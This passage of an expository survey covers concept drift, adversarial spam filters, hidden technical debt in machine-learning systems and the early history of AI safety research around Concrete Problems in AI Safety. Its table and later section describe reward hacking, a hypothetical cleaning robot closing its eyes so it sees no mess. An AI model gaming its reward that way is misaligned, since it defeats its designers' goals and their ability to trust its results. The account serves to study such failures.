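P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x with A(x) = x′.

A message that only just looks legitimate may therefore be suspicious, because a disguised message would look like that.

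Dalvi and colleagues compared a standard spam filter with one that anticipated the spammer's changes, using 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The standard filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer adapted and all 481 after the spammer added words to them. The filter that anticipated the added words missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages, while the standard filter blocked two. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the standard filter missed 408 spam messages and the other filter missed 164.

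These results are a best case for the filter, because the simulated spammer had exactly the costs and strategy that the filter assumed. The spammer also knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to attack it.

When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other, the two never reached a stable state. Once the spammer had used certain innocent words, the retrained filter stopped treating them as innocent. The spammer then stopped using them, so the filter came to treat them as innocent again, and the cycle repeated. A drift detector could report each change correctly, but retraining the filter in response would only lead the spammer to adapt again.

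### Doubtful benchmarks and missing labels

Testing a detector on real data is difficult because nobody knows whether drift occurred or exactly when. A popular test uses 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market in New South Wales, Australia, between 1996 and 1998. The task is to predict whether the price is above or below its average over the previous 24 hours.

In their 2004 paper, Gama and colleagues trained a decision tree on these data and tested it on the last day. Drift detection cut the error from 18.7% to 10.4%, matching the best result from an exhaustive search over 134 training periods. They called this an excellent sign, but a day contains only 48 records, so the number of errors fell from nine to five. Training on just the last year gave six errors. On the last week, with 336 records, drift detection lowered the error from 23.5% to 19.9%.

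Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, showed that predicting that the next label will be the same as the last one is right 85.3% of the time on the whole stream, because the labels stay the same for long periods. Only two of the ten adaptive classifiers that Žliobaitė ran did better, and a classifier with the Drift Detection Method scored 82.7%. Even random alarms raise the accuracy of a predictor that ignores the inputs and restarts after each alarm, from 58% with no alarms to 85% with an alarm at every step. High accuracy on this stream is therefore poor evidence that a detector has found any drift.

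Other results on the stream are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012) reports clear gains from a detector that gives recent errors more weight, but does not establish whether the detector found abrupt changes or the accumulation of gradual ones. Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues argued that several well-known real datasets have strongly dependent labels and may contain only minor changes.

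Researchers still use the electricity data. *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) describes the stream as a well-known drift benchmark, yet finds no major change in its own model's error, which settles around 14.6%, compared with 14.7% for repeating the last label. *AIBL* (2026) makes more careful claims. Because the data don't mark when drift occurs, it measures only how well each method predicts the next label and makes no claims about recovery times.

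Žliobaitė's own remedy was to compare every method with the rule that repeats the last label. Another approach is to adapt continuously, without detecting change. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) describes a simulation in which the correct boundary between two classes rotates steadily. A model that keeps updating becomes more accurate while the drift continues, so a detector based on rising errors would not signal the drift, and the model would not need a detector.

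Continuous adaptation still needs correct answers, or labels, as do the detectors above. If labels arrive 500 examples late, the alarm that came after 157 examples would come after 657. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. In their survey, Gama and colleagues describe an industrial boiler whose true fuel flow is never available and can only be estimated afterwards from past data. They also point out that where correct answers are easy to get, there is little need for automatic predictions. Partial substitutes are sometimes available. For example, a system that classifies the mood of tweets can use the writers' emoticons as labels, and a spam filter can occasionally ask its user about a message.

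Label-free detectors look for changes in the inputs, or in successive models of them. In *A stable and online approach to detect concept drift in data streams*, Costa and Mello (2014) wrote that such methods attract interest because an endless stream is hard to label, but that existing ones tended to be imprecise. Label-free detectors also miss any drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, such as when readers stop wanting a newsletter they once wanted.

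## Keeping learned systems reliable in production

A drift detector can detect that a model's errors have risen, but engineers still have to find out why. The world may have changed, or another team may have changed a data format, retrained a related model or deleted a database column. In ordinary software, an engineer can usually trace such a fault through the code. A learned system's behaviour also depends on its training data and the data it now receives. Companies tend to use machine learning for tasks that nobody can specify in code, such as recognising spam, so there is often no specification to test the system against.

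Software engineers call the extra work that a quick solution creates later technical debt, a metaphor that Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. A team that skips tests to meet a deadline saves time at first, but each later change to the untested code takes longer, and that extra time is the interest on the debt. Google engineers applied the idea to learned systems in a workshop paper, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* (Sculley, Davydov and colleagues, 2014), and in a longer version, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). They argued that learned systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code, plus others that arise between components and that inspecting the code doesn't reveal.

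### Entanglement

Sculley and colleagues summarise the main problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model weights each input in light of the others, so adding, removing or altering one input can change how it uses the rest. Changing the learning settings or how engineers select training data can have the same effect.

Suppose a delivery firm predicts trip times from traffic, and its engineers add rainfall as an input. Rain and heavy traffic often occur together, so retraining moves some of the weight from traffic to rainfall. If the rainfall feed later fails and reports zero every day, the predictions may be worse than before the engineers added it.

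Dividing the work among several models doesn't necessarily help. Suppose three pedestrian detectors vote on each image and the majority decides. Each errs on 10% of images, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when at least two detectors are wrong, which happens on

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of images. One team now improves detector A, so that it errs on only 8% of images, but all of these are images on which detector B errs too. A and B outvote C on those 8%. On the 2% where B errs and A doesn't, C joins B's mistake a tenth of the time, which adds 0.2%. The majority is now wrong on 8.2% of images, almost three times as many as before, although A's own test shows an improvement.

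A correction cascade creates a similar problem. Suppose the trip-time model's predictions are 5 minutes too low in a hilly district, and a local team trains a second model that takes its output and adds 5 minutes. Other teams then build further corrections on top. If the original team later fixes its model's error on hills, the corrected predictions become 5 minutes too high. Sculley and colleagues call the result an improvement deadlock, because improving any one component can make the whole system worse. They recommend either giving the original model inputs that distinguish the cases or accepting the extra work of building a separate model.

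### Dependencies nobody recorded

An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners. Suppose the delivery firm's crash-risk model writes its scores to a shared log, and the billing team starts using them to set delivery fees. If the model's engineers change the scores from a 0–1 scale to a 0–100 scale, fees could rise a hundredfold. Access restrictions prevent such undeclared use. Without them, engineers under deadline pressure will use whatever signal is convenient.

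The reverse problem is an unstable data dependency, an input that another team can change. Even correcting such an input can do damage. Suppose the delivery robot's distance sensor reads 20% short, and the robot has learned to brake when the reading is 8 metres. The true distance is then 10 metres, just enough to stop from 10 metres per second. After a technician fixes the sensor, the robot still brakes at a reading of 8 metres, but that is now the true distance, so the robot hits the obstacle at about 4.5 metres per second. The firm could have kept a frozen version of the old signal until engineers had tested the new one, although frozen copies go out of date and need maintenance.

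Some of a model's inputs add risk but almost no accuracy. In an example from Sculley and colleagues, a shop changes its product numbers but keeps both the old and new numbers as inputs. New products have only the new number, while the model still relies on the old number for some older products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the predictions for those products fail. Engineers can find such inputs by retraining the model without each one in turn and checking whether accuracy falls.

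### Feedback loops

In a direct feedback loop, a model influences its own future training data. Suppose an advertising system always shows the ad with the highest estimated click rate. A new ad with a true rate of 5% has a 36% chance of receiving no clicks in its first 20 appearances. Its estimated rate may then fall below that of another ad whose true rate is 4%. The system then stops showing the new ad, so it collects no data that could correct the mistake. The delivery robot had the same problem when it gave up a route after one false crash report. Showing some ads at random reduces the problem.

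Hidden feedback loops pass through the outside world and can connect systems that were built separately. One system may choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews. If the product system improves, users click differently on the reviews, and the review system learns from those clicks. Similarly, a bug in one investment firm's trading model can move prices and change the data another firm's model learns from, and neither firm could find the cause by examining its own code.

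### Glue code, dead code and Knight Capital

Glue code moves data into and out of a general-purpose learning package. Sculley and colleagues suggest that a mature system might be at most 5% learning code and at least 95% glue, though they give no measurements. Glue code is tailored to the peculiarities of one package, which makes it hard to try another. It is especially likely to build up in data preparation, where each new source adds another step, until engineers have to test the entire pipeline to know whether it works.

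Engineers often try an idea by adding an optional branch to the live code. Each branch is easy to add, but ten independent on-off switches give 1,024 combinations, too many to test thoroughly. Sculley and colleagues illustrate the danger with Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes in August 2012, apparently because of obsolete experimental code.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order gives a somewhat different account. Knight had stopped using one of its order-handling functions in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2012 its engineers reused the old function's switch for a new feature but failed to install the new code on one of eight servers. On that server the switch activated the old function, which kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' requests. The old function was a retired feature, not an experiment,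 and the software did not learn from data. The case supports deleting unused code, but it is not evidence about machine learning.

Settings can cause as much trouble as code. An engineer may have to remember that one input was recorded wrongly for four days in September, that another has no data before October, and that a third is missing from the live system and needs a substitute. Sculley and colleagues recommend reviewing settings as carefully as code and checking them automatically.

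For live systems, they propose checking that the average prediction matches the average outcome. If a model predicts clicks on 4% of ads and users click on 2%, something has changed. This test is far from sufficient, because a model that predicts the overall average for every ad would pass, but applying it separately to each country or type of user can locate a fault quickly. They also recommend limiting how many actions a system may take, such as placing bids or blocking messages, and raising an alarm when it reaches a limit.

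### Advertising at Google

Seven of the 2015 paper's ten authors had helped write *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013), which describes the system that estimated how likely Google search users were to click on each ad. An auction combined these estimates with advertisers' bids to decide which ads to show and what to charge. The model was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. It had billions of weights, made billions of predictions a day and learned continuously from the resulting clicks.

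Google's engineers scored each prediction before the model learned from the outcome, so they could use all their data for both testing and training. Their main measure was the chance that the model would rank a random clicked ad below a random unclicked one. Giving each weight its own learning rate cut this error by 11.2%, and they considered even a 1% reduction large.

Several techniques that had worked elsewhere did not help. Dropout, which had improved image recognition, usually made predictions worse. Averaging models trained on overlapping sets of inputs increased the error by 0.1% to 0.6%. Rescaling the inputs to a common size looked promising in early tests but ended up slightly harmful. McMahan and colleagues thought the rescaling might have interacted with the individual learning rates and the penalty on large weights, which would be a real case of entanglement.

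An overall gain can also hide losses for some countries or search topics, so the engineers built a display that compared models across hundreds of such groups. They always compared models on the same data, because some clicks are harder to predict than others and the mix changes during the day.

The auction needs accurate probabilities as well as a correct ranking. If users click on 5% of the ads to which the model gives a 4% chance of a click, the prices will be wrong even if the ranking is right. A separate calibration layer adjusted each prediction p, in the simplest case to γpᵏ, with γ and k fitted to past clicks. This allowed one group of engineers to work on the auction and another on the model. But adjusting the predictions changes which ads appear and so which clicks the system records. McMahan and colleagues noted that this feedback rules out theoretical guarantees without strong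 further assumptions.

Google built an index of thousands of input signals and the hundreds of models that used them. When a team withdrew a signal, the index identified every model that still needed it. McMahan and colleagues say this saved many engineering hours but do not measure the saving. According to a passage from the technical-debt work, quoted in the blog post *Ad Click Prediction* (2016), the index regularly let one team safely delete thousands of lines of code per quarter.

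### Advertising at Microsoft

A more accurate model can lower a company's revenue. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) analyses such a case at Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bing multiplied each advertiser's bid by the estimated chance of a click, and an ad appeared above the search results only if this score exceeded a minimum, the reserve. The click estimate for an ad did not account for the other ads on the page, and the engineers considered using the top ad's estimate to help predict clicks on the second ad. The table shows how often users clicked on the second ad in a sample of 4,000 pages.

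| Estimate for the top ad | All pages | Pages with a low estimate for the second ad | Pages with a high estimate for the second ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| High | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Across all pages, the second ad gets more clicks when the top ad is strong, but among pages with similar estimates for the second ad, it gets fewer. This is probably because people who want to buy something click more on every ad, which produces the overall pattern, while a strong top ad draws clicks away from the one below it.

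The new model would therefore estimate lower click rates for second ads shown below strong top ads. If an advertiser bids $2 and the reserve is 9 cents, an ad with an estimated click rate of 5% scores 10 cents and appears above the results. At a more accurate 4%, it scores 8 cents and moves to the sidebar, where fewer people notice it. Bottou and colleagues concluded that the better model would probably lose both clicks and money, though they warned that an unmeasured cause might reverse this conclusion. Their reasoning is sound, but the data support it only weakly, since chance alone could explain each difference in the table.

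The usual way to settle such questions is to give the new version to some users and compare results, but each trial typically took a couple of months. Bottou and colleagues instead used one randomised experiment to answer many questions. On every page in the experiment, Bing multiplied the reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and usually lay between about 0.5 and 1.7. Over five weeks they recorded 22 million pages. To estimate the effect of lower reserves, they reweighted these pages as Abe and colleagues had reweighted New York's tax records. For an 18% cut, a page with a multiplier of 0.6 counts 2.2 times and one with 1.3 counts 0.4 times. The weights were known exactly because Bing had drawn the multipliers itself.

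A separate group of pages actually used reserves about 18% lower. In that group, the number of prominent ads, the number of clicks and the revenue closely matched the estimates. The randomisation itself slightly increased the number of prominent ads but had no statistically significant effect on clicks or revenue.

The test excluded users' slow reactions by design. Bing assigned pages to groups without regard to who was viewing them, so a user who grew tired of ads would have affected all groups. Lower reserve prices might increase clicks this month but reduce the number of visitors next year. Bottou and colleagues therefore recommended also tracking signs of long-term satisfaction, such as human ratings of ad relevance.

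### Weak contracts

Programmers can build large systems from parts they didn't write because each part has a contract, a statement of what it will do with any permitted input. In the conference keynote *Two big challenges in machine learning*, Bottou (2015) argued that trained models offer only weak contracts and so disrupt this way of working. A sorting routine will sort any list, so a programmer can use it for purposes its author didn't foresee. But a trained object recogniser may return nonsense when its images are unlike those its builders tested it on.

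Such a model's contract is at most a low average error on inputs like its test data. If a team relies on the pedestrian detector's measured error of 3.8% and puts it in a night-time security camera, they will get no warning that its error rate is now 20%. Retraining with new night images may help, but it will also change the detector's behaviour for everyone who already uses it.

Data centres store files safely on disks that often fail, because the failure rates are known and fairly stable, and copies on different disks seldom fail together. By contrast, a learned component's error rate can change with every new use, and two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Engineers can strengthen what a learned component guarantees for a narrow purpose. For example, Google's calibration layer gave the designers of its ad auction probabilities that were approximately right on average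 for the kinds of ads and users on which engineers had fitted it.

### The ML Test Score

Google engineers later turned their experience into *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a checklist of 28 tests in four groups of seven.

| Group | An example of a test |
|---|---|
| Features and data | Does each input improve the model enough to justify its cost? |
| Model development | Is the model good enough on every important group of cases? |
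| Infrastructure | Can engineers quickly return to an earlier model? |
| Monitoring | Do the inputs have the same values in training and in live use? |

A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point if the test runs automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so a team cannot make up for missing monitoring with more tests of its data. A team with 6 points in each of three groups and half a point in monitoring scores 0.5 out of 7. Breck and colleagues regarded a score of 0 as a sign of a research project and a score above 5 as exceptional.

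Breck and colleagues applied the checklist to 36 systems at Google and found that even experienced teams were missing many of the tests. One team discovered that its inputs were produced by a file of about a thousand lines of code with no tests. Several teams had assumed that whoever supplied their data would notice any problem with it, which is another example of an unstable data dependency. The checklist evidently helped to find gaps, but the interviews could not show whether systems with high scores fail less often, and the half points and equal weights are matters of judgement.

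### How good the evidence is

Most of this evidence comes from experience reports, largely from advertising at two companies. The Google papers also share many authors, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Sculley and colleagues do not measure how often each problem occurred or what it cost, and they acknowledge that technical debt has no strict measure that a team could track over time. The mechanisms they describe are still credible, because most follow from how learned systems work, as the three detectors show, but this doesn't establish how common they are.

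Later researchers tried to measure the debt by counting comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut, such as "TODO: fix this properly". *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) reports that Bhatia and colleagues compared 318 machine-learning projects with 318 others and found that the machine-learning projects had twice the proportion of such comments, added debt 140 times faster and removed it 3.7 times faster. O'Brien and colleagues sorted the comments in machine-learning code into 23 types.

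These studies support the general claim that learned systems accumulate debt, but they hardly test the claim that the debt is hidden. Programmers can only leave comments admitting to shortcuts they know about, so the studies miss problems such as undeclared consumers.

### Language models and agents

Selvanayagam and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer data and found a smaller gap. Their software classified 3.95% of comments as admitted debt in projects built on large language models, 4.10% in older machine-learning projects and 3.23% in other software, with 159 projects in each group. But when they read 377 of the flagged comments from the language-model projects, they found that 44% were not debt. They did not check the other two groups in the same way, so the differences between groups may partly reflect classifier errors.

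Some of the debt was of a new kind. Thirty-two comments described workarounds for missing features in outside models and tools, code that depended on someone else's future update, or postponed tuning for particular hardware. They made up 22% of the 143 comments that could be classified, or 15% of the 211 genuine ones. One comment read "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3" (a tokenizer splits text into the units that a model processes). Such code has an unstable dependency on another company, which may release its update late or never.

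Deployment and monitoring accounted for 30% of the debt, pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) for 23%, evaluation for 8%, and alignment for 4%. Selvanayagam and colleagues attribute the low figures for evaluation and alignment to smaller and simpler jobs, but the projects may also contain less code of these kinds.

Their results on timing are less reliable. The median language-model project went 492 days before its first admitted debt, against 204 days for older machine-learning projects, and they suggest that language-model projects start cleaner. But they also report that the median file took 1,144 days, which is longer than the roughly 1,100 days from the start of their study period in November 2022 to the end of data collection in November 2025. The same measure for older machine-learning projects rose from 10 days in the original study to 441 in theirs. They attribute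 the rise to the projects' age, and they recognise that age also makes it a problem to compare old projects with young ones.

Prompts, the written instructions given to a language model, are another source of debt. *PromptDebt* (Aljohani and Do, 2025) searched 93,142 Python files and found that prompt configuration was the main source of admitted debt specific to language models. Instruction prompts accounted for 37.7% and prompts containing examples for 17.7%, which Aljohani and Do attribute to unclear instructions and poor examples. OpenAI's services were involved in 54% of the debt, but this may only reflect how many projects used them.

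For agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools, there is more theory than measurement. In *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) took 31 known kinds of debt in AI systems and worked out what each might become in a system of several agents. For instance, an agent could store a false statement in its memory and later treat it as fact, or pass it to other agents that act on it. They call the mapping an empirical contribution, but they derived it from earlier literature, not from observing agents. *Watts and Debts of Agentic Frameworks* (2026) is a plan for a study of admitted debt in agent software. The study is expected to find mostly problems of design, configuration and data dependency. Sculley and colleagues had described the last two in 2015.

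## Whether early safety researchers used this work, 2014 to 2017

Researchers concerned with advanced AI were citing Sculley and colleagues' first paper on technical debt within two years of its publication. Writers disagree about how much the shift toward alignment research owed to such work. Some describe AI safety as a continuation of older engineering, and others trace it to philosophers. Safety researchers could also have overlooked the older methods or reinvented them unknowingly.

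Agendas, workshop announcements and grant records help to decide between these accounts, though citations are limited evidence. Authors who cite a work probably know of it but may not have used its method. A missing citation is even weaker evidence, since authors leave out work they know when space is short. The best evidence of use is a passage that explains a method, discusses its limits and proposes what to do next.

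### The agendas of 2014 and 2015

In December 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, released its technical agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI's announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), quotes the agenda's premise that AI will one day exceed human intelligence unless a catastrophe intervenes. About six of the agenda's first ten pages are on "highly reliable agent designs". They cover how an agent can model a world that contains the agent itself, how it should make decisions and reason about logical facts it has not had time to work out, and how it can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Designs that tolerate errors and methods for learning human values get about a page each.

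MIRI later retitled the agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Its list of supporting papers includes work on decision theory, logical uncertainty and corrigibility, which is an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. None of those papers' titles mentions safe reinforcement learning, robust control or dataset shift.

Titles do not show what Soares and Fallenstein had read. They wanted topics that were tractable, uncrowded and focused, and safe reinforcement learning already had enough papers to fill a long survey. If they left it out because it was crowded, they were choosing where a small institute could contribute, and it would be misleading to say they ignored the field.

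Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote the research priorities attached to the open letter of January 2015, which about 8,600 people signed. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the priorities discuss accidents more briefly than that paper does and also cover several other topics.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems* had six authors, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and some had a background in the older subjects. Jacob Steinhardt had published a paper with Russ Tedrake on verifying the behaviour of nonlinear systems, a problem in control theory. Dario Amodei had worked on speech recognition, and *Concrete Problems* mentions that some of its authors had seen speech systems make confident mistakes on noisy recordings.

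Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They argue that researchers can study accidents without imagining a superintelligent machine, and that imagining one can make the discussion needlessly speculative. Their running example is a robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Older work cited |
|---|---|---|
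| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is faster | Reachability, robust MDPs |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | Feedback loops in advertising |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone because it can rarely ask about its owner | Learning from few or indirect labels |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Surveys of safe reinforcement learning, CVaR, H-infinity control |
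| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning products in an office | Importance weighting, change detection |

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when a thorough evaluation of its work is too expensive to carry out often.

By a rough count, 30 of the paper's 170 references concern safe reinforcement learning, robust planning and control, dataset shift, change detection or learned systems in production. Another 25 concern superintelligence, agents that tamper with their own reward, and related subjects. Most of the rest are about deep learning, econometrics, fairness and security. The count depends on how one classifies the references, but it shows that Amodei and colleagues were aware of the older research.

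"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that safe exploration and distributional shift have "a sizable body of prior work", while side effects and reward hacking have less. It says oversight also has less, though the gap is smaller.

#### Safe exploration

Amodei and colleagues call safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of the five problems. They refer readers to García and Fernández's survey and to a 2014 overview by Martin Pecka and Tomas Svoboda. They then describe six approaches in a few sentences each: risk-sensitive objectives, demonstrations, simulation, exploration within safe bounds, oversight by a trusted policy and oversight by people. Their citations include Tamar, Glassner and Mannor's method for CVaR, Moldovan and Abbeel's rover study and Thomas and colleagues' policy tests.

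"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) mainly questions whether the older methods would scale. Engineers can stop a learning helicopter from crashing by writing an override that makes it climb whenever it gets too near the ground. This works when the designers know the few things that can go wrong, but an agent that runs a power grid could fail in far too many ways for anyone to list. The paper also says that risk-sensitive methods had not been tested with deep neural networks, although it suggests that some could be adapted. These are reasons to extend the older methods, and they don't suggest that the ideas behind them were wrong.

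Amodei and colleagues cite some earlier work with little discussion. They write only that exploration within safe bounds "seems related to" H-infinity control, and cite a book on the subject. They cite nothing for oversight by a trusted policy. Their example is an aircraft that may dive as long as the trusted policy can pull it out in time, which is close to the backup policy that Hans and colleagues tested on a simulated turbine in 2008. Amodei and colleagues may have arrived at the idea independently, or may have considered it too familiar to need a source.

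#### Distributional shift

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" goes much further in its discussion of distributional shift. It describes importance weighting and its high variance when the two distributions are far apart. Its stronger objection is that nobody can test the covariate-shift assumption, which it considers a particular problem for safety because a system that relies on a false assumption may fail without warning.

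They therefore want a model to perform well often on unfamiliar data and to recognise when it is performing badly. One approach they discuss is to estimate a model's error rate from unlabelled data. If three detectors examine the same images, make their mistakes independently and all do better than chance, one can calculate each detector's accuracy from how often each pair disagrees. A detector's owner could then learn that it had become unreliable, even if nobody knew how to repair it. The method replaces one assumption with another, that the detectors' mistakes are independent, which may not hold.

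Another approach, from econometrics, is to use a model that specifies only some features of the data. For example, an engineer might assume that an outcome equals a weighted sum of the inputs plus an error that averages zero for every input. The correct weights then stay correct when the mix of inputs changes, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

Amodei and colleagues also adopt Bottou's idea of contracts, citing his 2015 talk and the first technical-debt paper. They think the most important weakness of learned systems is that their implicit contract promises good performance only if training and test data come from the same distribution. They mention concept drift only in a parenthesis, citing the 2004 paper on the Drift Detection Method, and set it aside for simplicity.

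It is fair to say that this part of the paper built on the older methods. Amodei and colleagues explain them, say where they fail and suggest combinations that they believed nobody had tried, such as connecting a detector of unfamiliar inputs to the cautious policies of reachability analysis and robust planning.

#### Side effects and reward hacking

The links to earlier work are looser where the objective is wrong. A designer might penalise side effects by comparing the world after the robot acts with the world as it would have been if the robot had done nothing. Doing nothing is a poor baseline for a robot carrying a heavy box, so Amodei and colleagues suggest starting from a safe but mediocre policy and improving on it. They call this "somewhat reminiscent" of reachability analysis and of robust policy improvement, citing a paper by Iyengar and another by Nilim and El Ghaoui for the latter.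 But the robust planning in those two papers does not start from a safe policy. Thomas and colleagues' test of a new policy against an existing one would have been a closer comparison.

The clearest omission is the constrained MDP. Amodei and colleagues write that a designer often wants a robot to do its task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", and they consider giving it a limited budget of impact. Altman's book treats problems of this form, yet neither Altman nor Borkar is among the 170 references. A reader who followed the reference to García and Fernández would have found a group of constrained methods. The omission did less harm than it might seem, because Amodei and colleagues were worried about harms that nobody had thought to list, such as a broken vase, and a hand-written cost function would have left those out too.

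"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes work on reward hacking as mostly theoretical, but it also draws on the experience of advertising companies. Citing Bottou and colleagues, it explains that if a system shows popular ads in larger type, a brief burst of clicks can make an ad permanently dominant. It adds that such a fault in an advertising system costs only some revenue until engineers fix it, but an agent that acts over long periods could do more damage.

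#### Other communities

Amodei and colleagues also describe groups outside machine learning. Researchers on cyber-physical systems, meaning computer systems that interact with the physical world, had formally verified an aircraft collision-avoidance system for the American authorities. Amodei and colleagues admire this work but note that formal verification is often infeasible for modern learned systems. They credit MIRI with studying several of the same problems "at a more philosophical level".

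Amodei and colleagues also mention a much older precursor. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni published "The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)", in which they asked AI researchers to formalise Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not harm people. They were mainly concerned with classical planning, where a program works out a sequence of actions from a complete description of the world. Their paper shows that the subject did not begin in 2014. Its treatment by Amodei and colleagues shows how easily such work is overlooked, since they list it among related efforts but do not return to it when they discuss side effects.

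### MIRI's agenda for machine learning

MIRI published a second agenda in July 2016, a month after *Concrete Problems*. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), introduces eight lines of research and relates them to both the 2014 agenda and *Concrete Problems*. The first is to train systems to notice and report when their training data leave it unclear how to classify a new case. This is close to Amodei and colleagues' demand that a model recognise when it is performing badly.

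Taylor (2016), with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, noted that many of the eight areas were already attracting interest from the wider machine-learning community. MIRI had promoted its earlier agenda partly on the grounds that few others worked on its topics, but it was now choosing topics it partly shared with other researchers. By 2016 MIRI was presenting part of its programme as a branch of machine learning, though this doesn't show that Taylor and her co-authors took their methods from safe reinforcement learning.

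In January 2017, Mallah combined the agendas into a single map of research topics, with headings such as monitoring, interpretability and audit trails (Mallah, 2017). Mallah states that the map borrows heavily from both MIRI agendas, *Concrete Problems* and the research priorities of 2015. Later readers could therefore encounter the older engineering work indirectly, through whatever parts of it these four documents included.

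### Workshops and grants

The two groups also met in person, at a workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" on 23 June 2016 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in New York. Its organisers were Steinhardt and Percy Liang of Stanford, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, Adrian Weller of Cambridge, and Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI. Steinhardt had co-written *Concrete Problems*, and Critch and Taylor were about to publish MIRI's second agenda.

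The topics in the call for papers closely matched those of the older reliability research. Steinhardt (2016), in *CfP*, asked how systems could detect and adapt to changes in their environment, including cases where the training and test data do not overlap at all. Other questions were how people could monitor large systems, and what to do when a system's own behaviour affects its training data. The call did not mention superintelligence, although it expressed hope that AI would be "robust and beneficial in the long run".

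A second workshop with the same name followed in December at NIPS (now NeurIPS), another leading machine-learning conference. According to NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, the organisers wanted to strengthen "the field of reliability engineering for machine learning systems". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which studies threats to human survival, co-sponsored the workshop. CSER counted 29 papers and described the workshop's purpose differently, as embedding safety in the wider field and encouraging leading AI researchers to publish on it.

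Funding also linked the two fields. The Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the open letter, recommended a $200,000 grant for Dietterich, who had worked in machine learning since the 1980s. The summary of his project, *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation*, describes agents that first make sure their actions avoid unsafe outcomes and only then maximise utility. Dietterich also planned to extend existing statistical methods so that predictive models could behave safely when they met a new kind of object. The same grant programme supported Paul Christiano's work on *Concrete Problems*.

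Shared workshops and funding make it likely that the researchers involved knew something about each other's subjects, but do not prove that either group changed what the other believed. This evidence covers only a few people, several of whom appear in more than one record. Steinhardt, for example, helped to write *Concrete Problems* and to organise both workshops.

### Dietterich's eight ideas

Dietterich was also president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional society for AI researchers. He gave his presidential address in early 2016 and published a revised version as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017). He argued that AI was not yet robust enough for high-stakes uses such as self-driving cars, surgery and power grids, then listed eight ideas from existing AI research. The first four deal with "known unknowns",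 the uncertainties that a model represents, and the other four with "unknown unknowns", the things it leaves out.

| Idea | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Robust optimisation | Planning against an adversary with a limited budget |
| Regularisation | Penalising complicated models |
| Risk-sensitive objectives | Maximising CVaR, for example |
| Robust inference | Reasoning with a whole set of probability distributions |
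| Detecting model failures | Flagging unfamiliar inputs and changes in the data |
| Causal models | Learning relations that carry over to new settings |
| Portfolios | Using several methods in case one fails |
| Expanding the model | Giving the system more knowledge |

Dietterich used the adversary to connect the first three ideas. Planning against an adversary that can make every parameter as bad as possible produces very poor plans, so he recommended limiting the total error it can introduce. In the example of the delivery robot with two districts, letting the adversary make only one district icy would remove the excessive caution of a rectangular model. For one standard type of linear classifier, penalising complexity is mathematically the same as preparing for an adversary that moves the training examples by a limited total distance. Dietterich took this result, and the robust interpretation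 of CVaR, from work by Mannor and his collaborators.

He illustrated unknown unknowns with his own group's software for identifying insects in streams, which assigned every image to one of the 54 categories it had learned, even a picture of a leaf. The group tried rejecting images on which the software had low confidence, but even at the best balance between the two kinds of error, this rejected 20% of the familiar insects and accepted 20% of the unfamiliar objects. In a test with letters of the alphabet, a separate anomaly detector did better than a standard confidence measure, but it had to reject half of the familiar letters to miss fewer than 5% of the unfamiliar ones.

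His example of a portfolio was SATzilla, a program that chooses among several methods for solving logic problems. It solved 92% of a set of test problems within the time limit, while the best single method solved 80%. Unlike most learned systems, programs of this kind can check whether a proposed solution is correct.

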